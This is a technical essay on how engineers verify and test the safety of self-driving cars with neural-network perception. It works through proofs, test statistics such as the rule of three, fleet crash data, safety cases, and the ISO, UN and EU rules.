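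The paper appeared on a preprint server in September 2026, but the experiments are older. A copy was online by September 2024, and Miao's master's thesis, *Safe Autonomy*, reported the same success rate in April 2024. YOLOv8n was a recent detector then, and a newer one might perform better in fog.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) learn an inverse contract that contains the true value with high probability. This is a more realistic aim for a contract learned from data, but it means the car's safety also holds only with some probability.

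### Controllers built from measured error rates

A limit on distance error is little help with a classifier that is usually right but sometimes completely wrong. DeepDECS, a method that Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, uses the rates of such errors to design the controller. It has three stages:

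1. Run the classifier on a representative test set and count how often it gives each answer for each true class. Keep separate counts for answers that pass or fail automatic checks, such as having a confidence of at least 0.8 or being locally robust.
2. Describe the system as a Markov chain, a list of states with probabilities of moving from one to another. Start with a version that assumes perfect perception, then add the measured errors.
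3. Search for controllers that meet the stated requirements and offer the best trade-offs between goals such as safety and speed. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a Markov chain, evaluates each candidate.

In the first application, a robot stops at a waypoint and decides whether to go on or wait. Another moving machine is nearby 80% of the time, and in 25% of those cases it is on a collision course. If the robot always went on, it would collide 20% of the time.

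The classifier missed 533 of the 5,621 collision courses in the test set, or 9.5%, and raised false alarms in 22% of the other cases. Only 180 of the misses had a confidence of at least 0.8. The robot can therefore avoid many collisions by also waiting when the classifier reports a clear path with low confidence. The effect on collisions and waiting can be calculated from the published counts:

| Rule | Probability of collision | Average number of waits |
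|---|---|---|
| Always go | 20% | 0 |
| Go if the classifier reports a clear path | 2.8% | 0.46 |
| Go only if it also has a confidence of at least 0.8 | 1.2% | 0.81 |

Calinescu and colleagues require the robot to complete its journey without a collision at least 90% of the time, but their model covers only one waypoint. Over ten similar waypoints, the second rule would avoid a collision 76% of the time and the third 89%, so both would fail a 90% requirement for the whole route. (Their worked example also divides the counts by the wrong totals, so the probabilities for each true class add up to two. The table uses their general formula, which is correct.)

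Their second application monitors the driver, not the road, in cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from data such as eye movements and heart rate. The controller then chooses among visual, acoustic and haptic alerts, and must keep both risk and nuisance within limits over a 45-minute trip. All the controllers designed as if the classifier were always right failed to meet these limits, but DeepDECS produced controllers that met them.

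Running both automatic checks took about 110 milliseconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for monitoring a driver. A pedestrian detector would need faster checks or a faster computer, because a camera that delivers 10 frames per second produces a new frame every 100 milliseconds.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore the check's result. The proof assumes that the error rates are known exactly. In practice, each added check doubles the number of groups in the test set, so the groups are smaller and the estimated error rates are less reliable.

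### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The RSS calculation gives a worst-case guarantee that the car won't run into the lead car under any combination of errors within the contract, however unlikely. If perception overstates the gap by 6% even once, the guarantee no longer applies. The car would probably still be safe, because the lead car is unlikely to brake at 8 m/s² at that moment, but the proof doesn't show this.

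A probabilistic guarantee allows some collisions but limits how often they happen, so it can account for missed objects. However, it is an average, and a robot that collides at 1.2% of waypoints overall may collide much more often in fog. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by measuring perception error rates separately for each environmental condition before adding them to the Markov chain.

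The DeepDECS model also assumes that classification errors are independent from one observation to the next. A model of a car approaching an obstacle would have to allow for errors that repeat from frame to frame, or it could greatly underestimate the risk.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of guarantee by proving that the controller tolerates every error the contract allows and then measuring how often perception violates the contract. If a violation occurs in at most one approach in 100,000, at most one approach in 100,000 can end in a collision, provided the model's other assumptions hold. They have to measure this rate per approach because a single bad frame can void the guarantee. If perception meets the contract in 99% of frames and an approach lasts 50 frames, up to half of all approaches could contain a violation.

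## Testing the assumptions behind the proofs

Suppose engineers have proved that a car drives safely whenever a set of assumptions A holds. A collision can then happen only if A fails, or if something goes wrong that the proof's model of the car left out, such as a burst tyre. So

P(unsafe) ≤ P(A fails) + P(fault outside the model).

For example, if outside faults occurred in one approach in a million, the earlier limit of one collision in 100,000 approaches would rise to 1.1 in 100,000. The inequality comes from the proof, but the numbers on its right-hand side have to come from tests or road use.

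### Testing A instead of the whole car

Testing A is often more convenient than testing the whole car. Engineers can run a new detector on old recordings and compare its output with the labels, without a planner, brakes or a road. They also learn more from each failure. A car that overestimates a distance by 4 metres on a quiet street probably won't crash, so a test that only counts crashes would miss the error. Testing A would reveal the violation and the component that caused it.

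It doesn't reduce the number of trials, though. If the target is one unsafe approach in a million, engineers who rely on the inequality alone must show that A fails in less than one approach in a million, which takes as many trials as showing the same thing about crashes. To run fewer trials, they must also know how often a violation of A ends in a collision. If one in 100 does, A can fail 100 times as often as the car may crash. The proof doesn't give this fraction, because it only covers what happens when A holds.

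Some assumptions are harder to test than the car itself, because a serious crash is obvious but recognising a violated error bound requires knowing the true distance. The assumption A can also be so strict that it fails on many drives that end well. The inverse contract that Miao, Darir and Mitra learned left out the true state in 8.8% of their test data, so the inequality gives almost no information about how safe their car was. Engineers also need data about other people's cars to test an assumption such as "the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s²".

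### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out any p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

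p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three says that after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials. The confidence refers to the test procedure, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 3/n would still pass all n trials about one time in 20.

In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues put the usual target for automated cars at no more than one fatality in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours of driving. They estimate that human drivers cause one every 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours, and add a factor of ten for drunk driving and other uncertainties. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet needs 3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without a failure, which would take a hundred test cars 34 years of driving day and night.

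Any failure during the test makes it longer, because the 3 in the formula grows.

| Failures during the test | Limit on the failure rate | Hours needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105 million |

Even a car ten times safer than the target has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30 million hours, and so of failing such a test. This is why published estimates can exceed the distance given by the rule of three. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, cite 6.62 billion test kilometres for showing an improvement on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. The rule of three gives about 2 billion, but it allows no accidents. Over the longer distance, average drivers would have ten fatal accidents, and the test cars could have up to four and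 still show a significant improvement.

The enlargement theorem guarantees that the enlarged box covers the label, assuming the detected box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the label. Suppose engineers test this assumption on 10,000 independent encounters with pedestrians and find no violation. They can conclude from the rule above that violations occur in fewer than 3 encounters in 10,000. If the car meets one pedestrian an hour, the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁴ violations per hour, which is 3,000 times the target of 10⁻⁷. If only one violation in 100 led to a crash, the limit on crashes would still be 30 times the target. A city car that meets 50 pedestrians an hour would need 50 times as many test encounters to reach the same hourly limit.

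### Frames, seasons and software versions

It is tempting to count frames instead of encounters. If each encounter lasts ten seconds at 10 frames per second, 10,000 encounters provide a million frames, and the rule of three seems to give a limit of 3 in a million. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a set of N frames is worth with the formula

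N/(1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of frames per encounter and r is the correlation between failures in the same encounter. With m = 100 and r = 0.5, the million frames are worth about 20,000 trials. With r = 1, they are worth only the original 10,000. Encounters can depend on each other too, for example if a test car passes the same bus stop every morning.

The trials also have to resemble the driving they are meant to represent. Suppose a detector violates its contract in one encounter in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. If 2% of the test encounters are at night, the test will find about 3 violations per 100,000 encounters. If 20% of customers' encounters are at night, they will experience about 21 in the same number of encounters. Topan and colleagues make the same point about a dataset with too many motorway miles, which can't support claims about city junctions. Engineers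 can calculate a separate limit for each condition, but they will have little data for the rare ones. Two hundred night encounters without a violation only show that the violation rate is below 1.5%.

Retraining a network in a software update also weakens old evidence, because past trials tested the old parameters, which the car no longer uses. If the controller and the perception contract stay the same, the proof about the controller still holds, and engineers only have to test whether the new network conforms to the contract.

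Developers can test the new network on stored recordings, but the final test should use recordings that played no part in choosing between versions. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 3/n, and release one that passes n trials without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

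### Safer than perception

Perception components are far from these targets. Fränzle and Hein note in *Safer Than Perception* that human drivers average well over a million kilometres between accidents that injure someone. At 50 km/h and 10 frames per second, a million kilometres is 720 million frames. They report that in poor visibility, detectors often find fewer than two thirds of objects and classify fewer than 90% correctly. They argue that any acceptable accident rate will be orders of magnitude below the misperception rates that engineers can achieve, or at least demonstrate, for a component trained on examples.

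A safety argument therefore has to show that most misperceptions do no harm, rather than treat each one as an accident. In the talk abstract *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle proposes combining statistical guarantees about the learned component with the architecture of the driving function and constraints from the physical world. Traditional safety mechanisms would then make up the difference between how well perception works and how safe the car has to be.

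Fränzle and Hein work this out for conditions that permit a risky manoeuvre. In their example, the manoeuvre is driving around an obstacle by using the oncoming lane. The car divides the road into a grid, and a classifier labels what occupies each cell. The car may use the oncoming lane only if its own lane is blocked and the relevant cells of the oncoming lane contain no pedestrians, cars or motorcycles.

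That last requirement combines 635 separate reports. If each report independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, an empty lane would appear empty less than 0.2% of the time, so the car would hardly ever overtake.

Physical facts can help, because real objects occupy more than one cell. Suppose there are 15 cells ahead of the car, and any flat obstacle that matters covers exactly six of them. "At least one cell contains an obstacle" and "at least six cells contain an obstacle" are then equivalent on the actual road, but not when the car evaluates them with an unreliable classifier. Fränzle and Hein assume that the classifier recognises an occupied cell 85% of the time and reports an obstacle in 20% of empty ones.

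| Cells that must report an obstacle | False alarm on an empty road | Missed obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | about 2 in a million |
| 3 | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

Changing the rule from one cell to six cuts false alarms by a factor of 16, but the car then misses one obstacle in six. Which error matters more depends on the manoeuvre. A false alarm is dangerous if it sends the car into the oncoming lane, and a miss is dangerous if the car would otherwise have braked. (The paper's formal definition of a false positive actually describes a miss, so anyone who implements it has to swap the two.)

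A finer grid can reduce both errors. If each cell is split into four, the obstacle covers 24 of 60 cells. If the classifier is equally accurate on the smaller cells, a rule that requires 20 reports would give false alarms about 1% of the time and miss about 0.3% of obstacles. Fränzle and Hein say the results improve exponentially with finer grids.

This improvement depends on cells failing independently, which Fränzle and Hein assume for simplicity and admit is unrealistic. They expect the effect to be qualitatively similar when failures are dependent. That seems too optimistic, because common-cause failures limit this method just as they limit a second sensor. If the network fails to recognise the whole obstacle 1% of the time, all 24 cells fail together in those cases, and no counting rule can bring the miss rate much below 1%.

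They also describe how a program could find the best rule automatically, by maximising correct detections while keeping false alarms below the socially acceptable risk. Their basic version becomes impractical above roughly 20 reports. They propose exploiting symmetry between cells to handle more, but had no experimental results when they wrote the paper. They leave correlations over time to future work, although a car most needs to account for these when it detects the same pedestrian in successive frames.

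### A proof between two test conditions

Test drives sample a few strengths of fog or darkness, and a network could fail at a strength between them. Ghalan and colleagues try to cover those untested strengths with a proof. They trained small neural networks to steer a car at 20 mph (32 km/h) in the CARLA simulator, using camera images. For each of two roads, a highway and a city arterial, they trained one network only on clear conditions and another on clear conditions plus fog, night and low sun.

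The method has three steps:

1. Render the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, for example. Blend the two images with a setting s, so that s = 0 gives the clear image and s = 1 the foggy one.
2. Divide the range of s into 16 intervals and use bound propagation to calculate how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image.
3. Average this deviation over all the views along the route and compare it with a tolerance.

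The tolerance comes from the width of the lane, which leaves the car 0.668 metres to spare on each side. A constant steering error of e radians moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by v²T²e/(2L) in T seconds. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car the full 0.668 metres.

Ghalan and colleagues also drove each network through the full-strength conditions, which allows a comparison between the drives and the proofs.

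| Road and training | Passed both | Failed both | Passed the drive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | Night, low sun | None |
| Highway, mixed | Fog, night, low sun | None | None |
| Arterial, clear only | None | Fog, night, low sun | None |
| Arterial, mixed | Low sun | None | Fog, night |

The two methods agree in 10 of the 12 cases. The highway results are weaker evidence than they look, because Ghalan and colleagues set T at the point where highway laps began to fail. They used the same value for the arterial. In the two cases that disagree, the proof fails because it lets the strength differ at each view, even though the views are only about 14 metres apart and night doesn't start or end over that distance.

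The proof limits only the average steering error over the whole lap, so it doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. The average can be low even if the error is large in one place. Suppose the steering error is five times the tolerance at ten consecutive views on the arterial and zero at the other 123. The average is 5 × 10/133 ≈ 0.38 of the tolerance, so the network passes. But the ten views cover 16 seconds, and by the paper's formula the car would leave its lane in less than one second.

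The proof also measures only the change from clear conditions. The mixed-trained network on the arterial already strays up to 0.4 metres from the lane centre in clear weather, yet the tolerance for the disturbance is still the full 0.668 metres. In low sun, this network passed the proof but used up the entire margin in the drive.

Ghalan and colleagues' most interesting result is that the clear-trained network's worst errors on the arterial came at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. At full strength, its average error was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it. The error reached 1.01 times the tolerance in fog, at s = 0.41, and 1.87 times in low sun, at s = 0.60. These errors don't explain why the car left its lane on every lap, as they claim, because it drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error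 was within the tolerance. It is more likely that the average hid a large local error, or that the car drifted to positions with views that weren't in the calculation.

They did not drive at intermediate strengths, so these predicted failures remain untested. The blended images may also differ from real fog. At a distance where thick fog leaves 1% of an object's contrast, fog half as dense leaves 10%, but an equal blend of the clear and foggy images leaves about 50%. The blend therefore makes the far end of the road much too easy to see.

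The paper compares its few minutes of computing per case with 10¹³³ test drives, the number of ways to assign ten strengths to 133 views. This exaggerates the advantage because the criterion is an average, so engineers can find the worst combination by testing each view separately, which takes 1,330 runs of the network on stored images. The proof also covers the strengths between those ten, which is still a real gain and would be more valuable if the criterion checked each stretch of road.

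### What crash records can show

Operating fleets provide the most empirical evidence. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, these rates correspond to about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers, a difference too large to be due to chance.

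Serious crashes are rarer, but the difference is still clear. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55. That implies Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Even at the upper confidence limit for three events, which is 7.8, the reduction would be 87% if the human figure is accurate.

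Waymo explains on its data page that it adjusts the human figure by excluding motorways, weighting towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and correcting for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from the US insurers' road safety institute, supports the overall result, finding 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The rate for crashes of all kinds was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

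Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car, so comparing Waymo's cars with that driver may mainly show the benefits of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for claims about self-driving software, but less for a pedestrian who wants to know whether the robotaxi is safer than the traffic it replaces.

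According to Clubic, Waymo doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. If its cars average 20 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. If there had been no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about twice the weakest target Topan and colleagues mention. But there has been at least one death. *Data*, a report on the news site Tucson.com, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was then hit by another car. If this counts as the only failure, the limit rises to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

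At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet adds about 2.5 million hours every quarter, so it could collect 30 million hours in three years. The stricter target of 10⁻⁸ would take 30 years. Waymo will change its software during that time, so the total will combine evidence about many systems. This is manageable for common crashes. Comparing the June figures with those to the end of March gives about 25 injury crashes in the latest quarter, or 0.5 per million miles, which suggests that newer software is no worse. One quarter is far too short to make the same comparison for deaths.

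Crash records also contain little information about the assumptions behind a proof. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had recorded six crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 81 for human drivers. These figures don't show how often a detector missed a pedestrian but another sensor, the tracker or luck prevented a crash. They also can't support an error bound for a car with different sensors.

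Engineers may find a weakness before it appears in crash data. In May 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Tucson.com reported that federal data contained no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix.

### Halos SAFE and simulated hours

NVIDIA addresses the shortage of test hours with Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation), a set of tools and procedures that combines simulation, hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in use. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* points out that the framework is neither a certification nor a guarantee that a car is safe. The brief by Topan and colleagues describes what appears to be an earlier version under a slightly different name.

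The brief gives separate targets for particular hazards. One example allows one dangerous conflict at junctions per 20,000 hours of driving. By the rule of three, showing this takes 60,000 hours without such a conflict, but engineers can greatly reduce the amount of simulation by selecting only the parts of the recordings that contain junctions. Another example allows one camera error relevant to lane changes per 10,000 hours. This is at least 1,000 times the rate allowed by the fatality target, so the rest of the system must prevent almost all such errors from killing anyone. This is another instance of Fränzle's gap, and the safety argument needs evidence that the rest of the system achieves that factor of 1,000.

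Engineers can extend the recordings with simulation. NVIDIA's software reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions, and engineers can then change the car's speed, delay a crossing vehicle or add a van that blocks the view. This works well for finding failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. But the rule of three assumes independent encounters, and a thousand variations of one junction are not independent, so using n = 1,000 would exaggerate the evidence. Topan and colleagues therefore base their statistical claims on real recordings and use the variations to cover rare situations.

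The simulator also has to reproduce the failures that would happen on the road. If it reproduces a share q of them, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/(qn) on the failure rate. This limit is 11% higher than with a perfect simulator if q = 0.9, and 100 times as high if q = 0.01. To check realism, Topan and colleagues replay a recorded drive in the simulator and compare the two outcomes. This check covers only situations that a car has already met, so it can't show whether the simulator reproduces a failure that no car has yet had on the road. If the simulator can't reproduce that failure, more simulated hours will never reveal it.

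Automatic analysis then searches the results for dangerous events. Topan and colleagues set it to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and people review the alarms to remove harmless ones. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses the only real failure in 60,000 hours, the engineers will report a limit of one failure in 20,000 hours when the evidence supports only one in about 12,700.

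## Arguing the whole in a safety case

Engineers use a safety case to argue that the proofs and test results they have, taken together, show that the car is acceptably safe. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes a safety case as documented evidence, with a convincing and valid argument, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment.

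The argument is usually a tree, with a top claim such as "the car hits a pedestrian in at most one approach in 100,000". Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly. Schwalbe notes that the arguments can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. A proof about a braking controller is deterministic, a measured miss rate is probabilistic, and a record showing that annotators followed written instructions is qualitative.

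When a proof depends on several assumptions, engineers can estimate the risk from each one separately. For a claim that follows from three assumptions,

P(claim fails) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + P(A₂ fails) + P(A₃ fails).

If a safety claim rests on several assumptions, the probability that it fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails, even if the failures are related. Suppose perception reports a pedestrian too late in one approach in 100,000, misjudges the distance in one in 200,000, and the brakes are too weak in one in a million. The claim then fails in at most 1.6 approaches in 100,000. The ISCaP template divides its risk budget among dangerous patterns of error in a similar way. An assumption with only qualitative support has no failure probability to add, so engineers must either measure it or explain why they can leave it out.

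### What the standards ask for

Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian. If a memory fault corrupted the camera image, the failure falls under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. If all the hardware and software worked as designed and the network didn't recognise someone in a dark coat, it falls under ISO 21448.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The rating, from A to D, determines how rigorously they must develop the software. For software, the standard lists methods rather than setting a maximum failure rate, and it recommends formal verification for the two highest ratings.

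Many of these methods don't suit a neural network. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) counted 83 methods in the edition then in force and calculated what share remain usable, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half the verification methods and half the testing methods remain. If there is a specification but people can't interpret the program, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain. A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor an interpretable program, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would apply.

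Salay and Czarnecki also explain why training doesn't count as verification. A trained model, they write, is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. A perfect score on the training examples is weak evidence, because the training procedure adjusted the network to get them right.

ISO 21448 requires engineers to find the conditions that trigger poor performance, such as low sun, and to reduce the risk from each. They must also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. The standard requires numerical targets for the remaining risk, but developers choose and justify them.

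ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, set requirements for the training and test data, analyse the causes of errors and monitor the component after release. They also write a safety argument for the component, which becomes part of the argument for the car. The document doesn't set an acceptable miss rate for pedestrians.

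UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. It lists topics that the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a set of driving tests. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the case is no longer true. For example, if the case claims that the tracker reports pedestrians within 12 frames, the manufacturer should keep measuring on the road how many frames the tracker takes.

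### UN and EU rules

Regulators have begun to use the ideas in these standards, which aren't laws themselves. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible tests and simulators, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

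Countries adopted identical rules in two votes, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. One vote was under a 1958 agreement that lets manufacturers sell vehicles made in one participating country in all the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't include this mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the rules for vehicle approval as UN Regulation No. 185.

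UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while a UN official quoted by The Korea Herald expected January 2027. January is more plausible under the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. The rules don't cover assisted driving, where a human driver supervises the system.

In March 2026, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer therefore can't get approval just by completing a fixed set of manoeuvres, and an assessor has to judge the argument. Under a European Commission proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), assessors may consider the claims in the safety case when they choose scenarios for confirmatory tests. If a manufacturer claims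 that its system detects every pedestrian within 12 frames, the assessor could test this with someone in a dark coat in front of a dark wall.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in a car park. It separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which includes hazards from "false/missed detection". Failing to detect a pedestrian is therefore a safety problem under EU law even if nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

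The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because the comparison uses overall risk, a car that hits more pedestrians at night than human drivers do could still pass if it prevents enough collisions with other vehicles. An assessor should therefore ask for separate figures for pedestrians.

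*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It removed the limit on the number of vehicles with automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, gives the previous limit as 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The European Commission started with valet parking, where cars drive themselves only inside designated parking facilities.

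The EU's 2022 performance requirements do not mention formal proof, and neither do the requirements that UN News and The Korea Herald list for the UN rules. A manufacturer could still submit a proof as evidence. On the EU application form, manufacturers report their validation methods and tools, their results and the uncertainty of those results, and a proof could support some of the results. It is less clear how much weight an authority would give it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on evidence, due for discussion in September 2026. An agenda on GlobalAutoRegs lists safety-case provisions and end-to-end systems for further discussion in December.

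### The missing premise

A written argument can look complete when it isn't. Cheng and colleagues checked their argument for the safety post-processor by translating it into logic and using PVS, a theorem prover in which a person directs a proof and the software checks each step. They wanted to prove this goal:

- **G1:** In every image from the ODD, the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians.

They started with two premises:

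- **E1:** The training data faithfully represent the ODD.
- **E2:** In every training image, the enlarged boxes cover the labels.

E1 and E2 do not guarantee G1. Suppose the car only meets scenes from its training data, so E1 is true. Suppose also that every enlarged box matches its label exactly, so E2 is true, but each label cuts off the pedestrian's outstretched arm. The boxes then leave the arms uncovered, so G1 is false.

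The problem is that E2 is about labels and G1 is about people. Cheng and colleagues therefore had to add a third premise, along with a fact about covering that is obvious to a person but not to PVS:

- **E3:** In every training image, the labels cover the pedestrians.
- **E4:** If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

In every training image, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3), so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian (E4). By E1, what is true throughout the training data is also true throughout the ODD, which proves G1.

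PVS checked only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The formal version doesn't define "cover" or "enlarge", or include the enlargement factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The same proof would work for a post-processor that made boxes smaller, although E2 would then be false for most detectors. The formal version also gives each image exactly one box, so it can't describe an image in which the network reports nothing. If "box" can mean a possibly empty list of boxes, a single missed pedestrian in the training data makes E2 false.

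### Why more confidence doesn't help

Some safety cases assign a level of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine the levels with a formula. Cheng and colleagues warn about doing this with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. If confidence in the evidence E1 and E2 is 100%, the formula could give 100% confidence in the claim G1, although G1 can still be false. They conclude that the result is only an upper bound on confidence.

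Suppose engineers are 99% confident in each of E1 and E2, and treat them as independent. The incomplete argument gives 98% confidence in G1. If they are only 60% confident that the labels cover the pedestrians, the complete argument gives 59%. More tests might raise their confidence in E1 and E2 to 99.9%. The incomplete argument would then give 99.8%, but the complete one would still give less than 60%. (G1 might be true for some other reason, but this argument wouldn't show it.)

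E1 causes a different problem, because its formal version is even stronger than it looks. Under E1, every relation between the network's boxes and the boxes that any other function assigns to images holds for all images in the ODD if it holds for all training images.

A function could assign a small box to every training image and a large box to every other image. By E1, since every training image gets a small box, every image in the ODD must get one too. But only training images get small boxes, so E1 holds only if every image in the ODD is already in the training data. No real car meets this condition, so the machine-checked proof gives no guarantee for a new scene.

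Engineers could restrict E1 to the one relation the proof uses: if the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in all training images, they do so throughout the ODD. The proof still works, but this premise contains most of what they wanted to show. It is better to replace E1 with measurements on new encounters. For each encounter, a box can fail to cover a person only if it fails to cover the label or the label fails to cover the person. So

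P(person not covered) ≤ P(label not covered) + P(label does not cover person).

Suppose engineers test 3,000 new, independent encounters and every box covers its label. They then check the labels in 300 of these encounters against more accurate measurements, and every label covers its pedestrian. By the rule of three, boxes fail to cover their labels in at most 0.1% of encounters, and labels fail to cover their pedestrians in at most 1%. The box therefore leaves part of a person uncovered in at most 1.1% of encounters. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the total has at least 90%. If no failures appeared, testing another 3,000 encounters would reduce the total only to 1.05%, but checking the labels in another 300 would reduce it to 0.6%.

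### One emergency-braking argument

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road in daylight, and a pedestrian standing in its path becomes visible at 40 metres. The car needs 23 metres to react and stop, as calculated earlier. The controller brakes when the reported distance falls to 28 metres. If perception overstates the distance by at most 3 metres, a reading above 28 metres means that the pedestrian is more than 25 metres away. The car travels 1.4 metres before the next reading, so it begins to respond at least 23.6 metres away and stops with at least 0.6 metres to spare.

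| Claim | Mechanism | Proved part | Assumption | Evidence for the assumption | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops before the pedestrian | Braking controller | It stops in time if the pedestrian is reported within 12 frames and the distance is overstated by at most 3 m | Braking of 6 m/s² and a response within 0.5 s | Brake tests with worn tyres and full loads | Drive more slowly if the car detects a slippery road |
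| Perception reports the pedestrian within 12 frames | Learned detector and tracker | Three consecutive detections always produce a report | The detector finds the pedestrian in three consecutive frames in time | Independent encounters in new recordings, with separate results for each condition | The lidar checker brakes |
| The box covers the whole pedestrian | Safety post-processor with a factor of 3.3 | An IoU of at least 0.5 is enough if nobody extends more than 5% beyond the label on any side | The IoU and the labels meet these limits | Tests on new images and an audit of the labels | No direct alarm, because the car has no labels on the road |
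| The distance is overstated by at most 3 m | Distance estimator | Nothing about the estimator itself | Errors stay within 3 m throughout the ODD | Comparison with surveyed positions | Use the shorter of the camera and lidar distances |
| The car brakes for a pedestrian the detector misses | Lidar checker | The algorithm separates obstacles from the road under stated conditions | The beams return, later filters keep the obstacle, and the lidar doesn't fail for the same reason as the detector | Tests of both channels together, including people in dark clothing | No third channel, so the car may hit the pedestrian |
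| The car drives only within its ODD | Runtime monitor | The program requests a stop when a measured value leaves the permitted range | The sensors measure fog and light correctly, and the permitted range is safe | Drives at the limits of the range with reference instruments | No alarm, so tests of the other mechanisms should include some fog |

The proofs all concern ordinary programs and geometry. None shows that the network finds the pedestrian, so measurements have to support that part.

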